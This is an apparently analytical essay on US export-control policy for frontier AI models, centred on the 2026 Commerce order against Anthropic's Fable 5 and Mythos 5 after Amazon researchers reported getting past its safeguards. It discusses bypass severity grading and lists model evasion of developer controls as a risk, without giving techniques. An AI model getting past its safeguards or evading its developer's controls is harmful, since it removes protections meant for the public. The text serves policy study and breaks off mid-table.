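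Kessler denied that the government had just taken Amazon's word. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House committee, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. The reported testimony includes no test results.

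The Amazon report established that a user could get certain output that the safeguards should have blocked, which is only part of showing uplift. An evaluator would also have to determine how much that output adds to what the same user could get elsewhere. Anthropic has published a comparison of that kind, but the government has not.

### The two grounds in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick relied on one provision of a statute and one of a regulation. The statutory provision is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technologies. Under the text in the United States Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the government has to act in two stages:

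1. The President leads a process in which several departments identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They have to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, what controls would do to its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.
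2. The Commerce Secretary sets controls on the technologies identified in this way. These may be interim controls, which the Secretary can impose by notifying a single person of the license requirement.

The statute's language about informing a person is good support for acting model by model, because Congress expressly provided for a notice to one company. But that language applies to technology already identified at the first stage, so on the plainest reading, Commerce can send a letter without waiting for a regulation only after the technology has been identified.

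Four House members, two from each party, raised this problem on June 18 in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, on what basis it could bypass it. Kessler later testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none. Commerce would therefore have to show that an earlier process had already covered this technology, or persuade a court that interim controls can come before identification. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

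The regulatory basis for these orders is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows the agency to tell a company that specific exports need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea.

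A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services, or its national guard. BIS names Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as examples. A military-intelligence end use is developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on weapons and other military items in support of one of these organizations. BIS needs to show a risk of only one of the two, so if the GRU is likely to obtain an item, the agency doesn't also have to prove what the GRU would do with it.

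Section 744.22(b) requires officials to judge that the risk of diversion is unacceptable, but it doesn't require measured uplift. A model's abilities matter because they make it more attractive to a spy service and more harmful if the service obtains it. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave this judgment a factual basis in the public record.

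Extending the section from about ten countries to the whole world is harder to justify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the section an odd choice for an order against all foreign nationals, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or use. The section also sets a presumption of denial for license applications, so on paper a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable 5 would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese army unit.

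A defender of the order could answer that a ban limited to Russia won't stop a GRU officer who opens an account posing as a student in Lisbon. The regulation does cover diversion, and the argument has some force for an exceptionally capable model. But it would also justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any useful online service, and Commerce could have addressed the same risk by ordering Anthropic to verify identities before giving foreigners access.

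Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, considered the legal framework "facially plausible" but the facts murky. Both grounds also require that a foreigner's use of a hosted model count as an export, which an Anthropic customer disputed in a lawsuit filed on June 23.

### How much did the bypass add?

Officials said the model had a serious flaw and the company would not cooperate. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senior officials told Politico that they turned to export controls only after spending hours asking Anthropic to work with them. One senior official said the company's response had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's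 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. If the suspicion was correct, it would be the best justification for acting within hours. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

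Anthropic's main defense was that other models could do the same things. It ran the tasks from the Amazon report on less capable models and found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested also produced the same demonstration of the single exploit as Fable 5, and it named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, a foreign intelligence service lost no capability on these tasks when Fable 5 went offline, because it could use a Chinese model that no American order covers.

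Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had more than a hundred signatories by later counts, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, cites a researcher who reviewed the findings and saw only "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

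These protests are credible because the signatories know the work and many of them compete with Anthropic or with each other. However, few of them are likely to have seen the Amazon report, and some were customers who wanted the models back. Their strongest argument is that the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 immediately stopped law-abiding security teams from using the models to find and repair flaws before attackers found them, while attackers could keep using whatever other models they had.

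An administration official responded to the comparison with other models by telling Axios that those on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. On this view, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had shown. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and the researchers had got past some of them within two days of the launch.

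Anthropic's tests found about zero uplift from the output that the researchers obtained, but the officials were worried about the uplift from what a more determined attacker might obtain next. A comparison limited to the tasks in the report can't show whether they were right to worry.

Anthropic graded bypasses by how much they unlock. A minor bypass gets the model to do something the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon bypass as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5.

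A minor bypass should raise the fear of a worse one more if strong safeguards would rarely allow it. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials start with a 10% suspicion that the safeguards are weak throughout, and that weak safeguards would yield a minor bypass within days 90% of the time. Finding one raises the suspicion to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%, if strong safeguards would do so 60% of the time, and to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, if they would do so only 10% of the time.

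Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some bypasses, and it believes every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to limited ones. That points toward the lower figure, as do the thousands of hours of testing. The same belief led Anthropic to warn that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A supporter of the order can accept the 14% figure and still favor a pause, because a few weeks offline may be reasonable if the alternative is a one-in-seven chance that anyone with an account can reach Mythos-level abilities.

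That is the best available argument for the June order, but it depends on a number that nobody published and on the pause doing little harm. A British member of parliament quoted by Nolan said the shutdown affected British hospitals and companies that had been using Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that others can unplug infrastructure that they control. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to alternatives and foreign countries to develop them. He says this happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. A short ban could do lasting harm if it convinces allies that they can't rely on American models.

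### Two weeks of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic traveled to Washington the weekend after the order and met officials almost daily. They reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

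On June 26, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic and the partners on his list no longer needed a license for their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export control. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the danger lies in unknown users, because the government could check a short list of organizations but not the whole public.

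Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

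Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses of the safeguards and patterns of misuse, to assign staff and computing power to joint research, and to work toward a voluntary industry standard.

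It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. One proposed criterion is capability gain, meaning how far the bypass takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. The government's public case lacks this comparison. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to discover. If officials had been able to score the Amazon report on such a scale in June, they and Anthropic would at least have been arguing about the same quantities.

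The outcome is encouraging for supporters of single-model orders. In less than three weeks, and without a new rule, Commerce got a repaired safeguard and a promise of early testing. It then removed the restriction. The letter may also have influenced other companies. After a government request, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to approved customers. Kessler told the House committee that companies have learned BIS can restrict a model if its developer stays out of the government's voluntary process for new releases.

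It's less clear that the repair removed a danger. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for an emergency order on June 12 looks weaker. The new classifier also addresses only one technique, and Reinsch, who has no stake in the dispute, doubts that any technical fix is permanent. By the order's reasoning, the next bypass of Fable 5 would be another reason to shut it down.

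Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the decision if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the license requirement and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. His public explanation on X was no more specific. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could learn that cooperation helps, but not what test result would keep its own model available.

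### One company at a time

The main weakness of a letter to one company is that outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same conflict. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

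The public evidence doesn't show what the officials' motives were. A capability line at the level of Mythos would explain why they acted only against Anthropic, since it had the only models above that line. But they stated this line only after the order, through an unnamed official, and never published a measurement that other developers could use to tell whether their models crossed it. The four House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, and requested the results if it had. Providing comparable scores in response would make single-model orders more credible than promising good faith would.

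Single-model orders could also discourage the reporting they depend on, since the government needs developers, partners and outside researchers to tell it what they discover. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A company has a reason to write fewer reports if it expects a report of a minor bypass to bring a worldwide shutdown within a day. Anthropic's promise to share such findings quickly shows that officials can get information by applying pressure, but a promise made to end a shutdown is weak evidence of what other developers will volunteer.

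### Conventional military uplift

No publicly known order of this kind has resulted from a finding of conventional military uplift. The June order followed evidence about software vulnerabilities. Lutnick's reference to military intelligence concerned who might obtain the models, and he cited no test of logistics, targeting or battle planning.

Section 744.22(b) would also be a poor basis for such an order. Suppose evaluators report the 24-point gain from the hypothetical logistics model, and intelligence shows that a Chinese brigade's supply staff plans to use it. Even if the gain were certain, the finding would not satisfy the section, because a supply staff is not an intelligence or reconnaissance organization. Commerce would have to show a separate risk that the model would reach military intelligence, or rely on another power, such as section 4817 or the neighboring EAR section, which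 covers military end users generally.

It would also be harder to act quickly. Amazon's warning led to an order in about a day, partly because exploit code is quick to check. The logistics study would probably take weeks to arrange, and its comparison with the open-weight model still would not settle whether the new one added anything. Officials who waited for that result would lose much of the speed that makes a letter attractive, but if they acted on an impressive demonstration instead, they would not know whether the order denied a foreign army anything.

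## The case for controlling chips and leaving weights free

A standing license requirement and an order against a single model both restrict the model itself. Some people would instead restrict the hardware that trains and runs models, and leave the weights unrestricted. American policy has been close to that approach since May 2025, except during the 18 days of the June 2026 order.

### Hardware and files

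Chips are much harder to move in secret than weights. Suppose a developer wants to train a trillion-parameter model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, using chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of the H200 from the American company Nvidia. A training run might achieve 40% of that speed in practice. Each chip would then perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the developer would need about 39,000 chips to finish in that time. The finished weights would take up 2 trillion bytes and fit on a portable drive.

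The chips also come from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. A government can regulate those few companies, ask where each large shipment went, and sometimes send inspectors to count the machines. In January 2025 BIS treated the ease of copying weights as a reason to license them. People who favor chip controls can argue the opposite, that because weights are so easy to copy, a license requirement will mostly bind companies that would have been careful anyway.

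The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank, wants export controls to concentrate on technological chokepoints. It names chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and "model know-how", so its list doesn't leave models out entirely. It expects well-designed controls to "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and field the most advanced AI, a more modest aim than stopping China from doing so.

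Khawam spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer, according to his Just Security biography, and now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute. He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but he thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate, since a downloaded model is useless without hardware to run it. How useful they are as a chokepoint depends on how much hardware the model needs.

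The other half of the case concerns the harm done by restricting models. In early 2025 the newsletter From the New World argued that the January rule would leave space for China to become the default technology partner of much of the world. It praised the rule's exemption for open models, which poorer countries can adapt cheaply. An article in Just Security argues that to comply with export controls, developers of open models would have to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, so its support for free weights shouldn't be taken as support for chip controls.

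The clearest evidence of lost customers comes from the June 2026 order. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the worldwide shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off their access. But Commerce had restricted hosted access, which the January 2025 rule did not restrict. A license requirement for weights would mainly have burdened developers that wanted to store models abroad and foreign companies that wanted to hold copies. Nobody knows how many of them would have turned to a Chinese supplier, because BIS never enforced the rule.

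### How the January 2025 rule ended

The Commerce Department dropped the rule two days before most companies had to comply. Reports give different dates because the department's press release has two versions, a PDF dated May 12, 2025, and a web page released on May 13. GAO noted that Commerce "announced" a rescission on the web page but "initiated" one in the PDF. Neither version removed anything from the regulations, because doing so would have required a new rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler instead instructed BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the old one.

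Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted the United States to stay at the forefront of AI innovation. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, reported that BIS also objected to "burdensome" regulatory requirements. Morrison Foerster described protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The rule had also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Far more companies buy those chips than will ever hold a leading model's weights, so the chip controls probably account for most of these complaints. None of the stated reasons is a judgment that weights are safe to export.

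The guidance BIS issued with the announcement also focuses on chips. Akin lists three documents, which cover the use of advanced chips to train AI models, ways to prevent chip diversion, and how an existing export prohibition applies to China's own advanced chips. Kharon read them as a narrower attempt to limit China's access.

Commerce promised a replacement. In the meantime, companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply with the old rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS described its plan as rescinding parts of the January 2025 rule and creating a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. It then sent a final rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026. By March 13 it had withdrawn the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

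Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce could set a rule aside by press release. Commerce replied that it had only started a process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026, finding that a blanket promise not to enforce had suspended companies' obligations in practice. It concluded that the promise was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The decision concerned procedure and did not revive the control on weights.

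BIS regulations therefore still included a control on model weights when Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic the following month. The export control expert Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk, a podcast about technology and China, that the administration was not enforcing the existing controls on models and had now introduced new ones.

An interim final rule formally ended the earlier rule when it took effect on November 19, 2026. In it, BIS wrote that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removes ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, along with several license exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It did not replace the entry for weights, so officials who want to restrict the export of a general-purpose model now have to use an is-informed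 letter or an end-use control, neither of which requires an entry on the control list.

### What BIS controls instead

The November rule closes a gap in the chip controls. A company headquartered in China needed a license to buy the most advanced American chips, but it could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

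BIS has now dealt with much of the rental problem through an end-use control, which requires a license when the exporter knows that the chips are bound for a data center that will supply such companies with a significant volume of computing power. BIS looks at where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Dublin. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

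"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 of these chips reach the limit (12,000,000 / 16,000). Morrison Foerster notes that data centers count as one if their operators link them to share work.

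Suppose a Malaysian company has 3,000 of these chips in Johor and rents them only to Malaysian banks. If it later lets a Shanghai company use 1,000 of them, it needs a license, even though no chip has moved. A data center that already had such a customer when the rule took effect has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. An operator that can't see what its customer is computing may have trouble telling whether the exemption applies.

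The Malaysian company would also need a license to import more chips, whoever its customers were. BIS now requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. An American cloud company building in Malaysia would not need one, as long as the exporter files reports. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

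These provisions suggest that chips are harder to track than the simple argument implies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, one of which matched Fable 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report. If Kratsios is right, a leading Chinese developer got around the hardware controls, and BIS responded by adding Thailand to its list and regulating data centers by customer.

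Chip policy has been no more stable than policy on weights. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its rules on selling some chips to China itself, ten months before it tightened the rules on rented chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began to judge applications for H200-class chips case by case. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule, which Commerce issued, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

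### Have the chip controls worked?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls on models or chips can't stop the spread of the most advanced AI. Alvin Graylin works on AI and China at Stanford and the Asia Society, and Jon Rosenwasser is a former budget director for the Senate intelligence committee. They grant that a model with strong offensive cyber abilities could give a hostile actor a real advantage if its safeguards failed, and that export controls could be justifiable in that case. But they argue that denying access has not kept the United States ahead and has taught other countries not to depend on it.

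Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They write that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions, because the restrictions forced Chinese companies to build cheaper systems of their own, which the companies then gave away. On OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that after Washington allowed some H200 sales, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying the chips, to build up demand for Chinese ones.

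Graylin and Rosenwasser see the same pattern in June 2026. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on a Chinese one. A Japanese laboratory also promoted its new model as free of export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. They may be right about the advertising, but developers need months to build a model, so the order can have changed little beyond the timing and the sales pitch. Low prices would explain much of the growth on OpenRouter, which also began long before the order, when BIS was not enforcing any control on weights.

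The narrowing gap is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have become with unlimited American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is skeptical of the controls but accepts that they probably limit the computing power of Chinese companies. It objects that developers now make much of their progress through more efficient algorithms and better ways of running models, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced highly competitive open-weight models despite the limits. An August 2026 article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls still impose meaningful costs and delays in areas such as chip-making equipment, and may buy time, but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

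FDD also promised only to buy time, which can be valuable if the government uses it. But more efficient training weakens the argument that chips are easier to control because developers need so many of them. If better methods let a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the developer would need 3,900 chips instead of 39,000, and those would be much easier to smuggle or rent.

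### A finding about an existing model

BIS's military reasons for the November rule are again forecasts about what large amounts of computation make possible. The license requirement depends on the number of chips and where the customer is headquartered, and the results of model tests don't affect it.

The limit is well suited to hindering training, but it does little about a model that someone has already trained, as a calculation with 750 chips shows. The chips again run at 40% of full speed for training. Each has 141 billion bytes of memory, like the H200, so 15 can hold the trillion-parameter model, and 20 leave some working space.

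| Use of 750 chips | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch (1.2 × 10^26 operations) | About 13 years |
| Fine-tune the finished model on 17 billion tokens (10^23 operations) | About 4 days |
| Run the finished model | 37 copies at once |

A Chinese company just under the limit could not train a competitive model of this size in any useful time. But it could adapt a finished one to military planning within a week and then serve a large staff, since each copy can handle many users. To prevent even one copy from running, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 20 chips, which would catch many ordinary business customers. A foreign army that had the weights and a few dozen suitable chips at home would not need to rent any abroad.

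Suppose evaluators report the 24-point gain from the hypothetical logistics model. If its weights are public, the chip rule will not stop a foreign headquarters from getting them. If the developer keeps the weights and sells hosted access, an officer who asks for a resupply plan uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that BIS counts as significant. The finding could persuade officials to be stricter with license applications for large data centers, which might slow the development of a stronger successor but would not reduce the uplift from the model the evaluators tested.

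Chip limits reduce harm more when the harm grows with the number of copies of a model being run. Attackers who search software for flaws can examine ten times as many programs with ten times as many copies, but a brigade gains little from a tenth resupply plan. Restricting chips may therefore contain some cyber uplift from a model that is already public, while doing almost nothing about uplift in logistics.

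Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, and every model produced export-controlled technical data in at least one category. The tests were a proof of concept and did not measure uplift. Nobody built the items to check whether the information was accurate. But the models already exist, so a rule about who may rent large numbers of chips does not affect them.

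A supporter of chip controls can reply that export controls on weights are the wrong remedy for military uplift. Truth on the Market argues that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to prevent misuse. They can do so without an export order. Once weights are public, hardware may be the only thing left to control.

This reply fails when a closed-weight model provides serious uplift and its developer won't restrict it. Officials believed they faced roughly that situation in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and govern them at home with rules that apply regardless of the user's nationality.

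## The case for a release law instead of export law

People with no strong view on chips also like Graylin and Rosenwasser's idea of domestic rules that apply regardless of nationality. They want a release law, which would cover users at home as well as abroad. Evaluators would test the model, officials would apply published criteria to the results, and the developer could appeal. Congress hasn't passed such a law, and for now the government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation.

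### What an export license can't cover

Under export law, an American citizen who uses an American model inside the United States does not receive an export, whatever he plans to do with the model. Even the June 2026 order, which was about as broad as an export control can be, did not bar Americans from using the two models. With a reliable passport check, Anthropic could have obeyed the order and kept serving every American customer, including any who knew how to get past the safeguards.

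Suppose evaluators repeat the logistics study with many more officers and confirm the 24-point gain, and no downloadable model gives a similar gain. Commerce sends the developer a letter requiring a license for any foreign person to use the model. The developer complies fully by keeping the weights on servers in Ohio, closing every account whose holder can't prove American citizenship or permanent residency, and moving its foreign engineers to other projects.

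If the leader of an armed group in Idaho is an American citizen, he can pass the check and ask the model how to keep forty fighters supplied while the police close the main roads. He gets the model's full help, and neither he nor the developer needs a license. If the developer has 20 million verified users and one in a million has plans like his, 20 such people have access. A foreign army could also pay an American to request plans and pass them on. The American might be breaking the law, but a developer that didn't know would still be in compliance.

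The US armed forces can also use the model at home without a license. Many officials would see this as a strength of export law. A model that helps a foreign headquarters will probably help an American one too, and a license requirement denies it only to the foreign one.

Export law does not address concerns about how the American military itself uses AI. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's overview of the new rules, describes Anthropic's effort in court to stop the Department of War (the Pentagon) from using its models for "all lawful purposes". According to the firm, those purposes include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. A release law might not help either, since one of the main bills in Congress excludes lawful federal activity from the risks it covers.

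### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic asked for a release law before the government acted against it. HSF Kramer reports that in June 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5, its chief executive published an open letter calling for more regulation to block unsafe public releases of powerful models. Anthropic (2026) gave the details that month in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the January 2025 export rule, so a large developer's logistics model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be covered. The process would work as follows:

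1. The developer tests its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk and publishes a summary of the results.
2. An independent evaluator examines the most capable models and the developer's unredacted reports, then publishes its own review.
3. A government agency checks whether the reports are complete, whether the evaluator was qualified and independent, and whether it had enough time and access.
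4. The agency can seek a remedy if one of these checks fails, or if the developer or the evaluator found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards on.

The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Congress could require the agency to go to court for any remedy, but let it issue temporary orders against imminent dangers. These orders would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Congress could also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and give developers a fast appeal.

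These safeguards address the main complaints about the June order, but they also serve the company's interests. One option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, so Amazon's warning would not have been enough in June. Officials would also have needed the developer or an independent evaluator to find a significant risk with the model's safeguards on. By Anthropic's account, the government's own testers thought the model's safeguards were extremely strong. This is a drawback of the proposal for anyone who believes the officials were right to act that Friday.

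Anthropic later drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only under narrow conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's account of the confidential text. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

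Neither document covers conventional military uplift. The framework's four risks are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Even if evaluators proved that a model greatly improved a hostile army's resupply plans, the agency would have no grounds to act on it. Anthropic expects the list to change, so Congress could add conventional warfare, but it would then have to decide how to treat a model that helps American forces just as much.

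### Independent support, and a dispute over standards

Legal commentators with no stake in Anthropic's business reached a similar conclusion about the June order. Just Security argued that unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have only "one-off, private directives", which keep the public uninformed about the threat. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized "recurring flip-flopping" and noted that the ban had shut out international partners' cyber defenders. Under a law on release and use, officials could have given those defenders access while denying it to American criminals.

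Supporters of a release law disagree about who should write the safety standards. On September 16, 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026). Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would write its own safety framework and face penalties for misrepresenting whether it had followed it. Under the coalition's plan, officials would decide how much military uplift is too much for every developer, whereas under Anthropic's, two developers might reach opposite decisions about the same 24-point gain.

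A mandatory test can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal under which the government's testing center, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so if six models arrived at once and CAISI had staff for four, two would be released without a finished evaluation. The institute also notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

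### The voluntary process

The voluntary channel that Mayer Brown described dates from President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, and is still in use. A company can show officials a model before launch, and the officials can ask the company to delay or limit the release.

On June 26, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the models more widely within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. The same day, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

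OpenAI's limited release kept the models from ordinary Americans as well as foreigners, which an export license can't do. But the government published no finding or criteria, and there was no formal order to appeal. The arrangement also came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so it's hard to know how voluntary it was.

The administration has since added promises about auditing. In September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It relies on self-regulation, with independent audits and internal controls. On December 3, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls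 a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that ignored its auditor's warning would break a promise, but the accord itself would give officials no power to stop it from releasing the model.

### Three bills in Congress

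*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What triggers a restriction | Does it bind? | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
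| Voluntary process under the June 2 order | Developers and the government, by agreement | A government request | No | In use since June |
| OpenAI's limited release | OpenAI, with a preview for the government | A government request | No | Began June 26 as a temporary step |
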